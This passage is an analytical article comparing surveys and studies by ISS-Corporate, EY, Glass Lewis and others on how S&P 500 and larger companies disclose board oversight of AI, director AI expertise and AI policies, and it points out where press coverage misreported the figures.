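ISS-Corporate compares these results with ISS's annual policy survey, published in September 2025. *ISS Policy Survey Results* (Dunshee, 2025) reports that 58% of investors thought it timely to expect companies that make significant use of AI to apply a global framework for assessing its risks. The survey's examples were the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. 41% of investors thought this expectation premature for most companies, as did 84% of the other respondents.

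According to the law firm Weil (2025), the survey received 165 responses from investors, mainly asset managers, and 83 from non-investors, mainly public companies. The previous year's figures were 199 and 126. The 58% therefore represents about 96 investors who chose to take part, and the question covered companies in all countries. This is reasonable evidence that investor opinion leans one way, but not that investors agree.

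The May paper also changes the question slightly. In a passage that Suljanovic quotes, ISS-Corporate writes that the 84% said it was premature for most companies to "disclose AI frameworks". According to Dunshee, the question was about *using* a framework, which a company could do without disclosing it. ISS-Corporate then takes the disagreement as a sign that 2026 would be a "tipping point year" for disclosure.

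The survey separately asked whether companies should publicly share how their boards oversee AI, and the two groups were closer on this question. Among investors, 54% favoured disclosure only where AI plays a significant role in the business, and 43% favoured it in all or most cases. Among non-investors, the shares were 73% and 13%. The investors' answers support Suljanovic's statement that nearly all of them wanted public disclosure of board oversight, though most wanted it only from companies where AI plays a significant role. The 22% and 6%, however, are shares of all companies, including those that make little use of AI.

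Dunshee reports that 69% of the investors surveyed agreed that disclosure does not necessarily mean a board has a solid understanding of AI. Forty percent said that only companies where AI is central or poses significant risks would need an AI expert or a dedicated committee, and another 38% said that most other boards could manage with outside advisers. More than three quarters, then, would not necessarily fault an ordinary company for having no AI expert on its board.

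## How were the figures used, and do other counts agree?

ISS-Corporate's figures reached mainly lawyers, company secretaries and readers of the trade press. An Australian trade site reported the first study four days after the press release of March 21, 2024. Nikitas's later post on Harvard Law School's forum was convenient for others to quote. *Is Your Board of Directors Integrating AI Governance Into Its Corporate Oversight*, an article on the technology site OODA Loop, copied its main findings from that post and credited ISS-Corporate.

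In April, *Benchmarking Board AI Oversight* (Morrison, 2024) passed the figures on to the Society for Corporate Governance, whose members help run boards and prepare filings. Cooley PubCo also reported them in May and said readers might be surprised by how few companies disclosed explicit oversight.

In *AI: Are Boards Paying Attention?*, Gesser, Regner and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, draw on the study to advise companies for which AI is, or may soon become, a critical compliance risk. They suggest that these companies assign AI oversight to the full board or a committee, train directors or recruit new ones, and record the board's work on AI in its minutes. The advice is sensible, but the 15% figure adds little to it, because a company with a critical risk needs oversight regardless of how many others mention AI in their filings. Recording the work in minutes also wouldn't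 affect ISS-Corporate's counts, because board minutes are private.

No major newspaper appears to have covered the studies. The largest outlet to cover them was the news site Axios, whose *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024) cited the first study as evidence that most boards lack the expertise to guide AI strategy.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Several writers credit ISS with ISS-Corporate's work. Gesser and colleagues attribute the first study to "proxy advisor Institutional Shareholder Services". Cooley PubCo and Morrison also name ISS. A director who thinks the study came from the proxy adviser could take its forecast about investors' expectations as a hint of future voting advice.

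*ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, is probably right to credit ISS, rather than ISS-Corporate, with the finding that more than 20% of the S&P 500 identified AI as a matter for board oversight in 2025. The note links to ISS's *2026 United States Proxy Season Preview*, a report for institutional subscribers. Frank and Parikh reported the same finding for ISS-Corporate, which published its own preview of the season, apparently with the same AI figures.

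A more serious mistake was to report disclosure of oversight as oversight itself. Nikitas wrote that about 15% of companies "provide some disclosure in proxy statements about board oversight of AI". Buncsi (2024), in *Despite risks, board oversight of AI still low*, shortened this to say that around 15% "provide board oversight of AI". Buncsi does give the three-part definition later in the article, so a careful reader could spot the mistake. The article also says that AI expertise is growing among directors, which the first study could not show because it covered only one period.

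Axios wrote in 2024 that just eight S&P 500 companies "have formal AI board oversight systems". Those eight were the companies that disclosed explicit board oversight of AI, and a company could qualify by listing AI among the topics its board had considered. The count may therefore include companies without a formal system and omit others that had one.

Gesser and colleagues kept the word "disclosed" but left out the definition. They presented the 15% with oversight and the 13% with an expert director as separate findings, so readers could not tell that the second group made up most of the first. Cooley PubCo and Morrison reported both the definition and the 1.6% figure for explicit oversight.

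In April 2026, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cited a "recent report" that found only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. Axios did not name the report, but the figure and wording match ISS-Corporate's first study. If that was the source, the figure was out of date, because it came from proxy statements filed in 2022 and 2023, and ISS-Corporate's figure had risen to 20.5% for 2024.

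### Counting companies or counting directors

The accounting firm EY provides the best outside check on ISS-Corporate's director figures. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) used data from another provider, ESGAUGE, and found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. ISS-Corporate's figures were 10.5% for 2022 and about 31% for 2025, so the two series are consistent.

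Henderson and Smith also found that companies cited AI experience for 5% of individual directors in 2026, up from 1% in 2022. The Conference Board, a business membership and research organisation, put the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise at 2.7% in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021.

These percentages are much lower than 37%, mainly because they count directors rather than companies. If ten companies have ten directors each, and three of the companies have one AI expert each, then 30% of the companies have an expert but only 3% of the directors are experts.

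By the same rough arithmetic, the S&P 500 has some 5,500 board seats, with about 11 directors on each board. EY's 5% is then about 275 seats, spread across roughly 185 companies. The Conference Board's 2.7% is about 150 seats, which could cover 30% of companies if no board had more than one expert.

That would match ISS-Corporate's figure of about 31% for 2025, but the match is misleading because ISS-Corporate also found that 6% of companies had four or more AI-skilled directors and 24% had between one and three. AI-skilled directors therefore held at least 240 seats, or more than 4% of the total, so The Conference Board must have used a stricter test or missed some disclosures.

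The Conference Board mixes up companies and directors in its press release. A subheading gives 51% as the share of companies that disclose technology skills among their directors, but the text below it gives 51% as the share of directors. Anyone comparing the 2.7% with ISS-Corporate's 31% needs to check first whether each is a share of companies or of directors.

EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) gives another reason to read the growth cautiously. It covers the 80 companies in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, that had filed both a proxy statement and an annual report by the end of July 2025. Of these, 44% mentioned AI in describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. Only 35% cited it in a director's biography; the rest of the 44% had just listed AI as expertise they wanted on the board. Most companies that added AI experience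 to biographies did so for existing directors, so part of the apparent growth in expertise, as in the Morgan Stanley figures, came from describing the same people differently.

### Larger companies disclose more

Glass Lewis found much more disclosure of board oversight than ISS-Corporate did, because it looked at larger companies. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies within the S&P 500. It found that 54% disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI, compared with the 22% that ISS-Corporate (2026) found across the S&P 500. If both firms had used the same test, about 54 of ISS-Corporate's 110 disclosing companies would be in the S&P 100, leaving about 56 among the other 400, or 14%.

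AI policies show a similar pattern. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, another Glass Lewis paper (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026), found that around 15% of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, had an AI policy in 2025. Among those with annual meetings in the first half of 2026, 21% had one.

| Companies | Period | Disclosed board oversight | Disclosed AI policy | Source |
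|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% | 45% | Wenger |
| S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% | 24% | ISS-Corporate |
| Russell 1000 | 2025 | Not given | About 15% | Castro and colleagues |
| 3,048 in the S&P 500 and Russell 3000 | January 2026 | 8% | 9% | ISS |

The publishers used different tests, so the table is only a rough guide to the effect of company size. Definitions affect the results even for similar companies. EY found that 25% of its Fortune 100 companies disclosed using AI frameworks, principles or guidelines, well below the 45% of the S&P 100 with a policy. Wenger also accepted a clear description of "ethical considerations", which may have increased the number of companies counted.

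The two groups look more alike on oversight. EY found that 48% of the Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16% a year before. The share that named a committee rose from 11% to 40%.

*Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) put ISS's 245 companies beside Glass Lewis's 54% without explaining why the figures are so far apart. A company secretary using the figures as benchmarks should choose the one for companies of a similar size. Saying nothing about AI is typical of the wider market, including small manufacturers, but puts an S&P 100 company in the minority.

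Wenger's figures also support treating policies and board oversight as separate disclosures. Only 28% of the S&P 100 disclosed both. Another 26% disclosed oversight without a policy, and 17% disclosed a policy without oversight.

Among the companies that disclosed oversight, 63% gave it to a committee and 37% to the full board. ISS-Corporate had found that the full board was the most common choice across the S&P 500 in 2024, but practice may have changed since. EY's *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee to oversee AI more than tripled in 2025, while ISS-Corporate's measure of explicit oversight at most doubled. These findings could both be right if most companies newly disclosing oversight gave it to a committee, or if some companies moved it from the full board to a committee.

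A single percentage also hides large differences in what companies write. Wenger compared three that all disclosed board oversight in 2025:

- Meta gave AI to its privacy and product compliance committee but disclosed nothing about directors' skills or training.
- Citigroup's technology committee reviewed AI trends and the bank's policies on generative AI. The bank named no AI experts on its board but said that its directors receive training on the subject.
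- Lockheed Martin kept the main responsibility with the full board and divided particular tasks among three committees. It also identified directors with AI expertise.

Meta's case also shows how much the definition of an expert matters. Meta named no directors with AI skills, but its chief executive, who sits on the board, would presumably have passed ISS-Corporate's career-based test because he runs a company that develops AI.

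### What do directors say?

Surveys of directors can pick up discussions that companies leave out of their filings. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of public company directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Axios cites a similar result from the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly one in three directors said AI was not on their board's agenda.

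These shares are far above the 22% of S&P 500 companies that disclosed board oversight in 2025, and the 8% in the wider market. Many boards therefore probably discuss AI without their companies disclosing it. The surveys measure this gap only roughly, because they include only directors who chose to respond, and some of the discussions may have been about business opportunities. Directors may also describe their own boards too favorably.

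Fewer boards discuss AI regularly. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports that 26% do so at every meeting, based on a global survey of 772 board members and executives.

In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee more effectively. Directors could choose up to three skills, so one whose board already had an AI expert might still have picked AI. The result is consistent with the rise in disclosed expertise, but it is a good reason not to treat one director's credentials as proof that the board knows enough.

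PwC also found that only 27% of directors rated expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity as very important in their next director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture. This agrees with EY's finding that companies mostly added AI experience to the biographies of directors they already had.

Survey estimates of how much boards know about AI differ. In the McKinsey survey that Axios cites, 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, of whom 25% said their board had low or no fluency, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 23% called it highly fluent. The two surveys used different wording and had different respondents, and neither tested what directors knew.

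### Does silence cost directors votes?

Neither ISS nor Glass Lewis appears to have a rule to oppose directors just because a company discloses no oversight of AI. *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*, by Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, summarises the changes ISS made for US meetings from February 2026. The changes cover voting rights, executive and director pay, share plans, and environmental and social proposals, but not board oversight of AI.

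ISS used to back most requests for reports or policies on human rights, but now judges them case by case. This could reduce its support for some shareholder proposals on AI, because shareholders have framed some of these as human rights requests, including one at Amazon.

Glass Lewis's benchmark guidelines for 2025 said the firm would generally not base its recommendations on AI oversight or disclosure unless problems with AI had caused shareholders material harm. In that case, it might recommend votes against the directors responsible. Governance Intelligence's *AI oversight tops Glass Lewis 2026 proxy season predictions as pressures mount* (2026) reports that the firm expected AI governance to be a leading concern for companies and investors in 2026, which is a forecast rather than a voting rule.

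It is unclear whether ISS will add a rule for 2027. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, Glass Lewis is phasing out its benchmark policy over two years and plans to offer clients several viewpoints in each report. A single Glass Lewis position on AI would then matter less.

Investors can still set their own rules, but in Glass Lewis's 2025 survey, 67% of US investors said they considered AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmarks or voting policies on them, Wenger reports. A year earlier, 65% had said that all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI. Support for disclosure by all companies was lower in ISS's survey, which also offered the option of disclosure only where AI is significant to the business.

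Shareholders show little sign so far of punishing the directors most likely to be responsible for AI. Henderson and Smith found that the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97% support on average in 2026, compared with 96% for all directors. Those averages combine companies that do and don't disclose AI oversight, so they could mask slightly lower support at the companies that don't.
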